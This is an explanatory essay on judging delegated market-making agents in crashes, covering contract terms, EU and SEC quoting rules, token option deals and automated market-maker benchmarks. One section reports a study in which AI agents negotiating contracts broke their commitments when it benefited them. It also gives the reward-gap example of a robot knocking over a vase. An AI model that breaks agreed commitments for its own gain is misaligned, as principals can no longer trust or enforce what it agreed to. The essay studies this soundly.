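# How to judge delegated AI agents in rare and extreme conditions, with market making as the main example

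## What is being judged when an agent makes markets for someone else?

People often hand a task to a person or system that can do it better or faster. Economists call the person or body that hands over the task and bears the result the principal, and whoever acts for the principal the agent. The agent may be a person, a firm or an automated system. An AI agent is one that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In ordinary conditions, a principal can judge an agent by its results. Judging an agent is harder in stress events, which are rare episodes, such as a market crash or a double engine failure, in which conditions lie far outside the usual range. The agent's conduct may matter more in those few hours than in the rest of the year, and the principal has probably never seen the agent in similar conditions.

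A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell an asset, so that other people can trade at once instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. In delegated market making, an agent does this for a principal on agreed terms. It is a good case for studying how to judge delegated agents in rare and extreme conditions because the parties write down the duties, the results are measured in money, and regulators and researchers have documented the crashes.

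### One trade

*Market Makers in Financial Markets*, a paper by Poser that the New York Stock Exchange published in 2021, gives the example of a stock that trades at about $100. A market maker offers to buy up to 300 shares at $100.00 and sell up to 200 at $100.05. The five-cent gap between its two prices is its spread. Two other traders also want to buy, one 200 shares at $100.00 and the other 100 at $99.98, so a seller can find buyers for 600 shares within two cents of the best price. That amount is the depth on the buying side.

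A seller arrives with 400 shares. The other bidder at $100.00 is first in the queue and buys 200, and the market maker buys the remaining 200. These shares are its inventory, which it holds only because somebody wanted to sell. If all goes well, it then sells them to a buyer at $100.02 and earns two cents a share, or $4.

The market maker does worse if the seller has 1,000 shares and will accept as little as $99.98. The market maker buys all 300 shares it bid for, the seller fills the other bids too, and 400 shares remain on offer at $99.98. The market maker now owns 300 shares bought at $100.00 each while the seller offers the same stock for less. It can wait, match the lower price, or sell immediately at a loss.

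The market maker's risk depends on why the big seller was selling. If the seller just needed cash, the price may well come back, and the market maker bears only inventory risk, the risk that its holdings lose value while it has them. But if the seller knew of bad news, the market maker suffers adverse selection, the loss from trading with people who know more about where the price is going. Suppose the news takes the stock to $99.00. The market maker has then lost $300 on a purchase from which it hoped to make $6, and it needs fifty good trades of that size to recover the loss. *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape*, a 2012 Bank of England article by Benos and Wetherilt, describes this as trading at a negative spread, buying high and selling low. The market maker usually can't tell at the time which kind of seller it has met, so when sell orders flood in, the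 prudent response is to widen its spread, offer to trade smaller amounts, or stop quoting.

### Who hands the task over

A market maker without a contract can leave the market. In the US stock market, Poser notes, firms that have not registered as market makers have no duty to keep quoting and may stop when conditions turn against them. A principal who wants a market maker to keep quoting in those conditions has to pay it to do so.

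Exchanges have long appointed market makers, and London's has had official ones since at least the early nineteenth century. According to Benos and Wetherilt, the market maker usually agrees to quote for a fixed part of the day, keep its spread under a limit, quote a minimum size and avoid large jumps in its prices. In return it gets lower fees, a stipend or some protection from competitors. They compare the arrangement to insurance, with traders paying a premium in good times for some continuity in bad ones. El Euch, Mastrolia and colleagues (2018) derived what an exchange should pay, treating the exchange as principal and the market maker as agent. Their best contract depends mainly on the path of the market maker's inventory and the volatility of the asset, so the exchange can't set the pay from a count of trades alone.

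Issuers, meaning companies whose shares trade or crypto projects whose tokens trade, also delegate market making. Investors pay less for something they may struggle to sell. In the model of *Market Making Contracts, Firm Value, and the IPO Decision*, this can stop a firm from listing its shares even when society would gain from the listing, and paying a market maker a fixed fee for a narrower spread can solve this problem. Crypto issuers often lend the market maker their tokens. One proposal to CoW DAO, the token holders' organisation behind a crypto trading protocol, provides for a one-year loan of 7.5 million COW tokens to the trading firm Wintermute, which may use them only to provide liquidity.

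The remaining group is the owners of pooled capital. They put assets into a common fund, a manager or a software formula makes markets with it, and the owners collect the fees and bear the losses. They mostly want their money back with a profit, while an exchange mostly wants trading to continue. An issuer wants some of both and may never have decided how to balance them.

### Ten million dollars and a bad afternoon

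Tokenomist, a company that sells data on crypto tokens, offers a sample of a clause that a principal could enforce: a spread of at most 0.5%, at least $25,000 on each side, for 95% of each calendar month, on named venues. A bare promise to provide liquidity on major exchanges is useless by comparison, because nobody can measure it. (Even the good clause needs a companion that settles who measures, how often and from what data.)

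In a larger agreement of the same general kind, an issuer gives an agent $10 million, half in cash and half in the asset. The agent must quote $100,000 on each side, within 0.5% of the market price, for 95% of a 30-day month. One afternoon the asset falls 40% in two hours. The agent stops quoting during the fall but quotes continuously at all other times that month. For simplicity, its gains and losses in the calm hours cancel out. It ends with $8 million, made up of its original $5 million in cash and an asset holding that has fallen from $5 million to $3 million.

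The agent did well by the contract's terms. It was allowed to be absent for 36 of the month's 720 hours and was absent for two. Its presence, the share of time during which its quotes met the agreed spread and size, was therefore about 99.7%.

Now suppose that it had stayed, and that panicking sellers had sold it $2 million of the asset at an average price 20% below the start. By the end of the two hours those purchases would be worth $1.5 million and the account $7.5 million. An issuer that wanted its capital preserved should be pleased that the agent left, since leaving saved half a million dollars. An issuer that wanted the market kept open should be annoyed. It paid for a buyer who would be there when others had gone, and half a million dollars may strike it as a fair price for that. (Even a willing agent has limits. At $100,000 a time, fifty full purchases would use up all its cash.)

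The same account statement supports both verdicts, so we can't choose between them until the issuer says what it was paying for.

### Fixed thresholds and comparisons

It also has to specify what the agent will be measured against. An absolute standard, such as the 95% presence term, is a fixed threshold or rule that an agent meets or fails whatever others do. A comparative standard measures the agent against something else that faces the same conditions, such as another market maker, a human doing the same job, or a reference strategy. A reference strategy is specified fully enough that anyone can compute its result afterwards.

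The verdict depends on this choice. If the issuer had added an absolute limit on losses of, say, 15% of the capital, the agent would have failed it by losing 20%. But the simplest reference strategy, which is to hold the $5 million in cash and the $5 million in the asset and never trade, also ends at $8.0 million. Relative to that strategy, the agent neither gained nor lost money, and the whole $2 million loss came from the fall in price of an asset that the issuer chose to hand over. However, this comparison leaves out the value of keeping a market open, which was the reason for hiring an agent.

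The same measurement can serve both an absolute and a relative standard. Tokenomist's *KPI Adherence Leaderboard* measures how fully market makers meet their contracts and ranks the firms by the result. Uptime, its nearest equivalent to presence, ranges from 9.24% to 100% across the 16 firms for which Tokenomist has a figure. These firms let an outside company connect to their trading systems, so they may not be typical, and because the contracts are private, an outsider cannot easily check how hard each firm's terms were. The two standards can give different results, since a firm with 90% uptime in a terrible month could rank first and still fail a 95% threshold.

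### Why the contract runs out

Even a better contract between the issuer and the market maker would leave gaps. Closing them all would take what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why nobody writes one. The parties can't think of everything, drafting and enforcement take effort, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, to renegotiate later or to let a third party fill it with better information. One side may also keep quiet because raising a contingency would reveal what it knows. That last reason fits market making rather well, because a firm that knows how much volatility makes its program switch itself off has little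 reason to tell an issuer who understands the risk less well.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that human contracts work even though their written terms leave things out. They borrow an example from the AI safety literature, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid per box under the same terms walks around the vase. She knows that courts and shared norms supply the rest of the agreement, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. A reward function, the formula that assigns a value to each thing an AI system might do, has no courts or norms to fill its gaps. They conjecture that any robust way to align AI systems with human aims will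 have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

They also pass on a warning from the economics of incentives, which they explain in a longer 2018 version. If only part of a job is measurable, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. A market maker's presence is easy to measure, so rewarding it strongly could draw effort away from good judgement in a crash, which is harder to measure.

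The vase argument depends on the worker being able to work out the unwritten term and on her facing consequences if she ignores it. Now that AI agents can read, working out the term looks like much less of an obstacle than it did in 2019, but the same isn't true of facing consequences. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, argues that language models are very good at working out what the parties to a human contract left unsaid, but that contracts between machines probably won't have any intent behind them to recover.

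In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents negotiated contracts in plain language and then carried them out. They left out useful contingencies, got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did, and broke their commitments when they benefited from doing so. The tests did not include arbitration or renegotiation, so the agents lacked much of what makes human contracts work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account would predict bad behaviour under those conditions, but it is not obvious how to provide similar support for AI agents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that an agent built on a language model typically exists for one task and then disappears, which leaves nothing to punish. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the law generally does not treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, though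 the people or companies behind it may remain liable. In delegated market making, the sanctions therefore fall on the firm that runs the program, and it is up to the firm to build them into what the program does.

The law of agency has a related idea called implied authority, which lets an agent do some things that the principal never expressly mentioned. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this with AI systems acting on imperfectly specified objectives. It also criticizes computer scientists for neglecting both loyalty and the third parties who deal with an agent. In market making, those third parties are everyone who relies on the quotes.

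Even an agent that read the norms perfectly and cared about them would struggle during a crash, because the norms conflict. Benos and Wetherilt write that trading venues expect market makers to withdraw in extreme stress to protect their capital, but this is when the market needs them most. The vase example has hard versions too, and a crash is much more like the one Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine, in which the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, than like the easy version.

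### Specification, testing and luck

Three difficulties are tangled together here, and a cure for one does little for the others.

The right conduct is hard to specify. The issuer could partly fix this, for example with a contract term that requires the agent to keep quoting in a crash until doing so has cost $500,000.

Even with that term in place, the issuer still would not know whether the agent would follow it. Crashes are hard to test for because most months contain none, and an agent that has always stayed in the market in calm conditions might shut down at the first large price move. The issuer can stage an artificial crash, but the agent might act differently in a real one.

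And suppose that a real crash does come and the issuer watches all of it. The outcome still mixes skill with luck. One agent may have stopped quoting because it correctly judged that the sellers knew something. Another may have stopped because its server failed. Both end with $8.0 million. Luck also enters through what the price does next. On 6 May 2010, in the episode known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped by around 9% and recovered within minutes. If the asset in the example had bounced back completely in the same way, the agent that stayed would have come out ahead:

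| | Price stays 40% down | Price recovers fully |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops quoting | $8.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Agent keeps quoting and buys $2 million on the way down | $7.5 million | $10.5 million |

The agent has to choose a row in the first few minutes, before anyone knows the column.

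## What does a fixed rule require of a market maker in a crash?

A fixed rule can take part of this choice away from the agent. If the contract obliges the agent to quote, it quotes, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether leaving the market would have been wise. The rule's terms determine how much of the choice it removes, and most quoting duties have the same four terms.

A maximum spread limits the gap between the market maker's two prices. Weaver's *Minimum obligations of market makers*, a study that the UK government commissioned in 2012, gives the example of a 4% limit, under which a market maker that bids €8.00 must offer to sell at €8.32 or less. A minimum size stops it from meeting that limit with an offer for a handful of shares. The third term is presence, and the fourth is the period over which the parties average it. The averaging period matters because a market maker that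 stops quoting for two hours misses a quarter of an eight-hour trading day but only about 1% of a month of such days.

Exchanges have set these terms very differently. When Weaver surveyed them, London required market makers in its order-driven stocks to keep quotes up for 90% of the day, while Deutsche Börse required 50%. New York required its designated market makers to match the best price in the market for only 10% or 15% of the day, but matching the best price is harder than just having a quote.

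### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, sets a minimum duty for investment firms that make markets by algorithm. A firm must sign an agreement with a trading venue if, on half of the trading days in a month, it posts firm buy and sell quotes at the same time, of comparable size and at competitive prices, and trades with its own money in at least one instrument for at least 50% of the day's continuous trading. Sizes are comparable if they differ by no more than 50%, and prices are competitive if they fall within a maximum spread that the venue sets. The duty therefore applies whether or not the firm calls itself a market maker.

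Once it has signed, the firm must maintain quotes of this kind in at least one instrument for at least 50% of continuous trading hours. The regulation requires this percentage to be calculated for each trading day, excluding the opening and closing auctions. It doesn't set the width of the spread.

Eurex, a large German derivatives exchange, uses that freedom to set different limits for different products. Its parameters for use from November 2024 include a default limit on the gap between bid and ask for products without their own incentive scheme (Eurex, 2024). For equity index options with a bid between 4 and 20, the limit is 20% of the bid, so a market maker that bids 10 may ask up to 12. For futures on single stocks priced above 50, the limit is 0.4%, so the duty under the same law is loose for one product and fairly tight for another.

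According to Eurex's *Market-Making and Liquidity provisioning*, a regulatory market maker has to meet the requirements in at least one product on a monthly average, although its own regulator may impose different rules. A monthly average is more lenient than the daily calculation in the regulation's text, since a firm can make up for a bad day with good ones. But even under the daily calculation, a firm can be away for four hours of an eight-hour day, so it could sit out a two-hour crash without an exemption.

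### When the duty lapses

The regulation has exemptions all the same, and they depend on which of three states the market is in. In normal conditions the minimum duty applies. It also applies in stressed conditions, which each venue defines by significant short-term changes in price and volume. There, venues that must run a market-making scheme (those trading liquid shares and certain related products) also have to set out incentives that reflect the extra risk. Trading that resumes after a volatility interruption always counts as stressed. In exceptional circumstances the duty stops. The list of these is exhaustive:

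- Extreme volatility sets off volatility mechanisms, such as automatic trading halts, for the majority of instruments in the relevant segment of the venue.
- There is war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage.
- Trading becomes disorderly, and there is evidence of serious system delays, multiple erroneous orders or insufficient capacity at the venue.
- The firm can't manage its risks prudently because of a technical failure, because of problems with regulatory capital, margin or access to clearing, or because a ban on short selling prevents it from hedging.
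- For instruments other than shares, a suspension period under the EU's separate transparency regulation is running.

The European Commission explicitly excluded regular and pre-planned news from the circumstances that allow a firm to stop quoting. A firm can't stop just because a central bank is about to announce an interest rate.

The first exemption lifts the duty when buyers are likely to be scarcest, but only if safeguards have been triggered across most of the segment. If the issuer's asset from the earlier example traded on a venue with these terms, its 40% fall would not suspend the duty unless most other assets in its segment had also triggered their safeguards.

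The exemption for a firm's own problems has an odder effect. On a plain reading, it excuses the agent that stopped quoting in that crash because its server failed, but not the one that stopped because it correctly judged that the sellers knew something. Both would still pass the 50% test. The distinction makes some sense as law, since a court can verify a server failure more easily than a judgement about strangers' motives. But it would mislead a principal deciding which agent to hire again.

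### Quotes that nobody means

A duty to quote requires very little of a market maker unless it also limits the price. Until December 2010, a US market maker that didn't want to trade could offer to buy a stock at a penny and sell it at $100,000. Such offers are called stub quotes, and their prices are so far from the market that the market maker doesn't intend anyone to accept them. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, explained when it announced a ban that stub quotes let a market maker nominally meet its duty to quote both sides. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, some orders traded against stub quotes, and those trades were a significant share of the ones that exchanges later cancelled.

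The ban ties the market maker's quotes to the best prices on any US exchange. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010), quotes in large stocks had to be within 8% of the best price for most of the day and within 20% near the open and close. Quotes in smaller stocks had to be within 30%. A quote could drift a further 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to move it back.

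If the best bid is $100, a market maker in a large stock can bid $92 and comply. If everyone else retreats and the best bid falls to $60, it can bid $55.20. The band follows the market down, and the rule doesn't require anyone to slow the fall. Nasdaq proposed software that would post and adjust the minimum quotes automatically for its market makers, which suggests that compliance takes little judgement. The SEC's aim was modest, though. It wanted fewer trades at irrational prices, and a bid of $55.20 in a $60 market can serve that aim.

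Fixed rules can require more than this. Under the New York Stock Exchange's old price continuity rule, which Weaver describes, the exchange's appointed specialist in a stock had to make its price move in small steps. If the price was due to fall from $5.00 to $4.80 and the smallest step was five cents, the specialist had to buy at least a minimum amount at $4.95, $4.90 and $4.85 on the way down. One estimate that Weaver cites is that specialists lost an average of $938 a day from this duty, but made an average of $14,878 a day per stock from their privileged view of other people's orders. The exchange could impose such an expensive duty because it also gave specialists a lucrative monopoly. It has since given up that system.

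### Why let the market maker leave?

The US duty also stops during a trading halt and resumes only after the first ordinary trade on the stock's main exchange. The SEC's reason was that market makers should be able to absorb material information before they have to quote again. Without that pause, the rule would cause adverse selection, because a market maker would have to offer prices based on what it knew before the news, and anyone who had understood the news faster could trade against it.

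A market maker that spends all its capital in the first hour of a crash can't quote in the second, and if it fails, its customers may lose it for good. That is presumably why the European list mentions regulatory capital and margin. Weaver points out that traders without obligations may stop trading when a stock becomes too volatile, which could leave the market maker that has to quote as the only source of liquidity. It will expect this and charge more from the start.

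A crash duty is still possible, but somebody has to pay for it. Benos and Wetherilt compare a market-making agreement to insurance. In those terms, an agreement with a broad volatility exemption is a cheap policy that excludes the largest claims. It may be sensible to buy, as long as the buyer knows about the exclusion.

The UK may soon revoke its version of the European rule, partly because of this exclusion. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, proposes this in its consultation *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026). It argues that, given the exemptions for extreme volatility and disorderly trading, the requirements are "not necessarily effective" in stressed markets. It adds that commercial incentives already drive most market making, that compliance is costly even for firms that aren't active market makers for most of the day, and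 that the duty may deter firms that would provide liquidity on more flexible terms. A small number of respondents said the framework gives useful oversight of market making, and some would have preferred to loosen it, for example by allowing different sizes on the two sides of a quote.

The consultation closes on 16 October 2026, and the FCA aims to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027, so the UK rule stands for now. For the EU, Better Regulation's legal database page *Article 3 Exceptional circumstances* gives the exemptions as they apply from January 2018 and lists no known changes.

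I'm not sure the exemptions help the FCA's case as much as the costs do.

 A regulator that found the exemptions too broad could narrow them and keep the duty.

### Token agreements and pay in options

Private contracts can be much stricter than the European minimum. *The State of Crypto Market Making*, a report that the crypto market maker LO:TECH commissioned in 2025, says a token issuer's agreement typically sets a target of $100,000 in total orders within 1% of the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and the best offer) for 95% of trading hours. Crypto markets trade day and night, so few hours are exempt.

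The importance of these targets depends on how the issuer pays the market maker. Under a retainer, the issuer pays a monthly fee and can usually end the contract by giving notice. Under the more common loan and option model, the issuer lends the market maker tokens to trade with and, instead of paying cash, grants it call options, which are rights to buy some or all of those tokens later at a fixed price.

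Suppose a firm borrows a million tokens worth $1 each and has the option to buy them for $1.20 each at the end of the term. If the market is quiet and the price ends at either $0.90 or $1.10, the option is worthless. If the market is turbulent and the price is equally likely to end at $0.20 or $1.80, the firm gains nothing in the first case and $600,000 in the second, or $300,000 on average. The average token price is $1 in both markets, but the option is worth more in the turbulent one because the firm doesn't have to use it when the price falls.

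None of that $300,000 depends on good quoting. Worse, a firm that stops quoting can make a market more turbulent, and LO:TECH lists pulling liquidity to increase an option's value as an abuse. LO:TECH competes with the firms it is warning about, and it doesn't estimate how often this happens. The incentive isn't always this bad. Firms commonly hedge by selling some of the borrowed tokens early on, which can depress the price, but a firm that keeps adjusting its hedge will buy tokens back as the price falls.

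Tokenomist's *Loan and Call Option Model* concludes that measurable targets for spread, depth and uptime matter more under this kind of pay, because they must serve the purpose that the fee serves in a retainer. It also suggests spreading the options over several prices and having them cover less than the full loan. The issuer also needs a way to act on a missed target. LO:TECH warns that option deals often run for one to four years with no straightforward way to end them early, and advises issuers to insist on early exit rights and, where possible, a term of 6 to 12 months.

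### Thirty-six hours of absence

Even a strict target can allow an agent to be absent during a crash. In the running example, the agent was allowed to be away for 36 hours in the month, and it was away for two hours during the crash, or 0.28% of the month. A target of 99% would still have allowed 7.2 hours. The issuer would have needed a target above 99.7% to make this absence a breach by itself, and then a few hours of server maintenance would have been a breach too.

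The agent also chooses when to use its allowed absences. Quoting costs it most in a crash, so an agent that pursues only profit and the target has an incentive to save them for crashes. It can automate this. Eurex offers options market makers a tool that counts the contracts traded against their quotes within a few seconds and puts the remaining quotes on hold if the count exceeds a limit the market maker has set. This is sensible protection against a flood of trades, but a crash can also produce such a flood and trigger the tool.

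One remedy is to weight presence by trading volume, so that an hour counts for more when more people want to trade:

volume-weighted presence = volume traded while the agent's quotes met the terms ÷ total volume

Suppose the crash accounted for 20% of the month's trading. The agent was present for the other 80%, so its presence falls from 99.7% to 80% and it fails. Each crash hour now accounts for about 10% of the month's weight, so to pass, the agent could have missed at most half an hour of the crash, and only if it was present for the rest of the month.

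| How the issuer measures presence | Result | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| By time, over the month | 99.7% | Met |
| By time, on the day of the crash | 91.7% | Missed |
| By volume, over the month | 80% | Missed |
| By time or volume, over the month, leaving out the crash as exceptional | 100% | Met |

The last row shows why an issuer should read the exemptions before arguing about the formula. If the contract exempts the market maker during a crash, its performance in the crash won't count, whatever weighting the formula uses.

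Volume weighting also has problems. Nobody knows the weights until the month is over, so the agent can't tell during the crash how much an hour's absence will count against it. Fake trades, which LO:TECH also lists among the industry's abuses, would distort the result. And if buyers disappear and trading nearly stops, the hours when the agent's absence did the most harm will get very little weight.

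A separate target for stressed hours avoids most of this. The issuer could define stress in advance, say as a price move of more than 10% within an hour, and then allow a wider spread and pay extra for staying in the market. Some exchanges already do something similar. IOSCO's *Liquidity Provision in the Secondary Markets for Equity Securities* (2020), a survey by the international body of securities regulators, found that venues may relax or suspend spread and quoting requirements in stressed markets. Some also refund all the fees of market makers that provide liquidity in those conditions, or pay a monthly premium based on the number of instruments in which the firm met its obligations. The issuer would still have to decide how much it was willing to lose, since staying in the market cost half a million dollars in the example.

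### Are minimum obligations worth the cost?

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that the agent knows it in advance and the principal can check compliance from logs. The European regulation makes checking easier by requiring firms to flag the quotes they post under an agreement and keep separate records of them. Almost all the venues in the IOSCO survey monitor their market makers, mostly by electronic checks during the day or at least once a day. A firm that falls short may get a warning letter, lose its benefits, pay a fine or have to leave the program. A few venues also publish rankings. None of these checks requires knowing the agent's reasoning, which helps when a firm keeps its algorithm secret and would help just as much with an AI agent.

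There is decent evidence that market-making duties help in ordinary conditions. Every empirical paper Weaver found on these duties concluded that they improve market quality, with most of the benefit going to small companies whose shares rarely trade. In Sweden, listed companies paid a market maker around €35,000 a year to keep the spread under an agreed limit. Spreads fell by more than half, and the average company's value rose by more than €1.4 million, about forty times the annual fee.

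That ratio is probably too favorable to apply elsewhere. The Swedish companies chose to buy the service, and those that expected to gain most had the most reason to buy it. Companies were also more likely to sign up around the time they issued new shares, when other things about them were changing. Companies with very wide spreads mostly didn't buy it, perhaps because market makers would have charged them too much.

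The Swedish results are also compatible with the FCA's view that the UK rule adds little. The Swedish companies negotiated a tight spread and paid for it, whereas the European regulation imposes a low minimum on firms that were already quoting. Even if the FCA is right about the regulation, the Swedish results give a principal some reason to think a contract could help.

The evidence for crashes is much thinner. Weaver himself doubts that obligations prevent them, and notes that the New York market crashed in 1987 even though its specialists had duties. He compares market makers to fire marshals, who can't save the building but can get more people out by making them walk. IOSCO collected its information before the COVID-19 market turmoil, so its survey can't show whether the stress incentives worked then. Judging by their terms, the Swedish contracts weren't written with short crashes in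 mind either. They typically required the spread to stay within its limit for 85% of the trading day, which leaves 72 minutes of an eight-hour day uncovered, longer than the Flash Crash lasted.

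## What trading strategy can a market-making agent be measured against?

A principal can use a quoting duty to check whether a market maker was present, but not whether its trades were good. To judge the trades, it helps to compare their result with what a reference strategy, meaning a sensible alternative, would have earned in the same market. The simplest reference strategy is to hold the assets, which left $8.0 million at the end of the crash in the running example. Much of the work on better reference strategies comes from crypto, where some market makers follow a one-line formula.

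### A market maker that follows a formula

An automated market maker (AMM) is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone at prices set by a formula. The pool's owners deposit the assets and share the trading fees. Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, treat such a pool as an investment, rather like a mutual fund that follows fixed rules. They note that version 2 of Uniswap, a widely used AMM, has under a thousand lines of public code, which nobody can change once it is running. The pool therefore can't choose to stop trading during a crash, although its owners can withdraw their assets.

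Uniswap's version 2 uses a constant-product formula. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, it accepts any trade that leaves x times y unchanged, apart from fees. Its price for a very small trade is y/x. When the market price P differs from the pool's price, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between venues) trade with the pool until the two match. Writing the constant product as L² gives

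x = L/√P and y = L√P

so the pool's total value is

V = Px + y = 2L√P.

The pool's value is proportional to the square root of the token's price. If the price quadruples, the pool's value only doubles, because the pool sells tokens as the price rises. It buys tokens as the price falls.

Suppose the issuer in the running example had put its $10 million into such a pool, as $5 million in cash and 5 million tokens worth $1 each. After the 40% fall, the pool would be worth $10 million × √0.6, or about $7.75 million before fees. It would have bought about 1.45 million tokens for $1.13 million. Holding the original cash and tokens would have left the issuer with $8.0 million, about $254,000 more.

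### Holding and rebalancing

Crypto traders call this shortfall impermanent loss, because it disappears if the price returns to where it started. Milionis and colleagues use a small example to show why the name is misleading. A pool starts with one dollar and one token worth $1.00. The token's price moves to $1.40 or $0.60 with equal probability. It then either returns to $1.00 or moves another $0.40 in the same direction.

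The pool is compared with two references. The first holds the original token and dollar. The second, the rebalancing strategy, always owns the same number of tokens as the pool but trades them at the market price instead of the pool's price.

When the price falls to 60 cents, arbitrageurs sell 0.291 tokens to the pool at an average of about 77 cents each. The rebalancing strategy buys the same number but pays only 60 cents each, so it ends up with about 5 cents more cash than the pool.

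| Price path | Holding | Rebalancing | Pool | Pool's shortfall against rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to $0.60 | 1.600 | 1.600 | 1.549 | 0.051 |
| Falls to $0.60, returns to $1.00 | 2.000 | 2.116 | 2.000 | 0.116 |
| Falls to $0.60, then to $0.20 | 1.200 | 1.084 | 0.894 | 0.190 |
| Rises to $1.40 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.366 | 0.034 |
| Rises to $1.40, returns to $1.00 | 2.000 | 2.062 | 2.000 | 0.062 |
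| Rises to $1.40, then to $1.80 | 2.800 | 2.738 | 2.683 | 0.055 |

(The paper's text gives the lowest price as $0.40, but the values in its figure only work with $0.20.)

When the price falls and then returns, the pool ends level with holding, while the rebalancing strategy earns 11.6 cents by buying and selling the same amounts at better prices. It buys at 60 cents and sells at a dollar, whereas the pool buys and sells at about 77 cents. Milionis and colleagues describe the pool as an inefficient bet on the price coming back, since it only breaks even if the price returns and loses more than the rebalancing strategy if it doesn't.

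The pool's shortfall against this strategy is called loss-versus-rebalancing, or LVR. It grows at each step along every path in the table, but the gap between rebalancing and holding can be positive or negative and averages zero. From $0.60, rebalancing ends at 2.116 or 1.084 and holding ends at 2.000 or 1.200, and both average 1.600.

### How fast the loss builds up

LVR has a simple formula when the price moves in very small steps. Suppose that the market price rises from P to P + dP. Arbitrageurs buy dx tokens from the pool, which raises its price from P to P + dP along the way, so the pool sells at an average price of about P + dP/2. The rebalancing strategy sells the same number of tokens at P + dP. The pool therefore receives less cash, by

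½ × dx × dP.

The pool's formula determines how many tokens it sells. Since x = L/√P, a price change of dP makes it sell (L/2)P^(−3/2) × dP tokens, and the loss becomes

(L/4) × P^(−3/2) × (dP)².

A fall in the price produces the same loss, because the square is positive either way. If the volatility is σ, the squared price changes over a short time dt add up to σ²P²dt. The pool thus loses Lσ²√P/4 per unit of time. Dividing by its value, 2L√P, leaves

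loss per unit of time ÷ pool value = σ²/8.

At a daily volatility of 5%, the pool loses about 0.03% of its value a day, or $3,125 on $10 million. At 40%, it loses 2% a day, or $200,000. A pool that charges a 0.3% fee would need about $1 million of trading a day to cover its loss at 5% volatility and about $67 million at 40%.

LVR depends on the path of the price as well as where it ends. If the 40% fall were smooth, the rebalancing strategy would buy at every price on the way down and end with almost exactly the pool's $7.75 million. If the price fell in ten equal percentage steps, LVR would be about $28,000. If it fell in one step, LVR would be the full $254,000. The shortfall against holding is $254,000 in all three cases, and any part that isn't LVR comes from owning more of the asset while its price falls.

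### Taking market risk out of the comparison

A holder's position stops matching the pool's as soon as the pool trades. After the fall to $0.60, the pool owns 29% more tokens than the holder, so every later price move changes the difference in value between them. The rebalancing strategy always owns as many tokens as the pool, so a price move changes the value of both by the same amount. Any difference between them comes only from the prices at which they traded.

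Milionis and colleagues checked how much this matters with a year of data, from August 2021 to July 2022, on a Uniswap pool of ether and the dollar token USDC. They subtracted the profits of various references from the pool's own result, including fees:

| What they subtracted | Average return, per year | Standard deviation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.20% | 42.08% |
| Holding from the start | 17.46% | 27.08% |
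| Rebalancing once a day | 5.04% | 2.87% |
| Rebalancing once an hour | 9.75% | 0.90% |
| Rebalancing once a minute | 9.04% | 0.39% |

Fees minus the loss that the σ²/8 formula predicts came to 8.16% a year, close to the results for frequent rebalancing. Movements in the price of ether accounted for 99.991% of the variance in the pool's raw returns. A researcher using raw returns to study what makes a pool perform well would need about 11,664 times as much data for the same precision.

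In *Impermanent loss and loss-vs-rebalancing I*, Alexander and Fritz (2025) simulated 20,000 random price paths with constant volatility. Loss against holding and LVR had the same average but very different distributions. Most paths ended near their starting price and had little loss against holding, while a few had large losses. LVR was similar across most paths. An issuer that compares a pool with holding will therefore usually underestimate what market making costs, and then see an unexpectedly large loss in a month when the price moves a long way.

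The comparison with holding also depends on when it starts. Suppose the price in the running example falls 40% in one step and later recovers in one step. Over the whole period, the pool loses nothing against holding. But if the comparison restarts after the fall, the pool loses $254,000 on the way down and $328,000 on the way up. LVR is the sum of these two losses, $582,000, because the rebalancing strategy restarts the comparison after each step.

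### A rebalancer that pays its costs

Nobody can carry out the rebalancing strategy, because it assumes free trades of any size at the exact market price. Willetts and Harrington (2024), in *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing*, replace it with a rebalancer that pays an exchange's commission and half the spread on every trade. Their rebalancer holds the same share of its value in each asset as the pool does, instead of the same number of tokens, which lets them compare pools with more than two assets. They subtract the rebalancer's value from the pool's, so a positive result means the pool did better.

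Willetts and Harrington simulated pools of bitcoin, ether and the dollar token DAI with market prices from January 2021 to June 2024, using 1,600 versions of a strategy that buys more of whatever has been rising. Even with arbitrageurs as the only customers, the pools often beat the rebalancer, except at the lowest exchange commissions. Adding some ordinary traders improved the pools' results further. The usual finding is the opposite, because a pool without fees can never beat a rebalancer that trades without costs. Willetts and Harrington work for QuantAMM, a company that develops pools of this kind, so an independent test would be valuable. They acknowledge that a bad investment strategy is still bad when it is carried out efficiently.

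Comparing the pool with the frictionless rebalancer shows how much money the pool lost to arbitrageurs. Comparing it with the rebalancer that pays costs shows whether the owner could have done better by rebalancing on an exchange, which is more useful to an owner deciding where to put its money.

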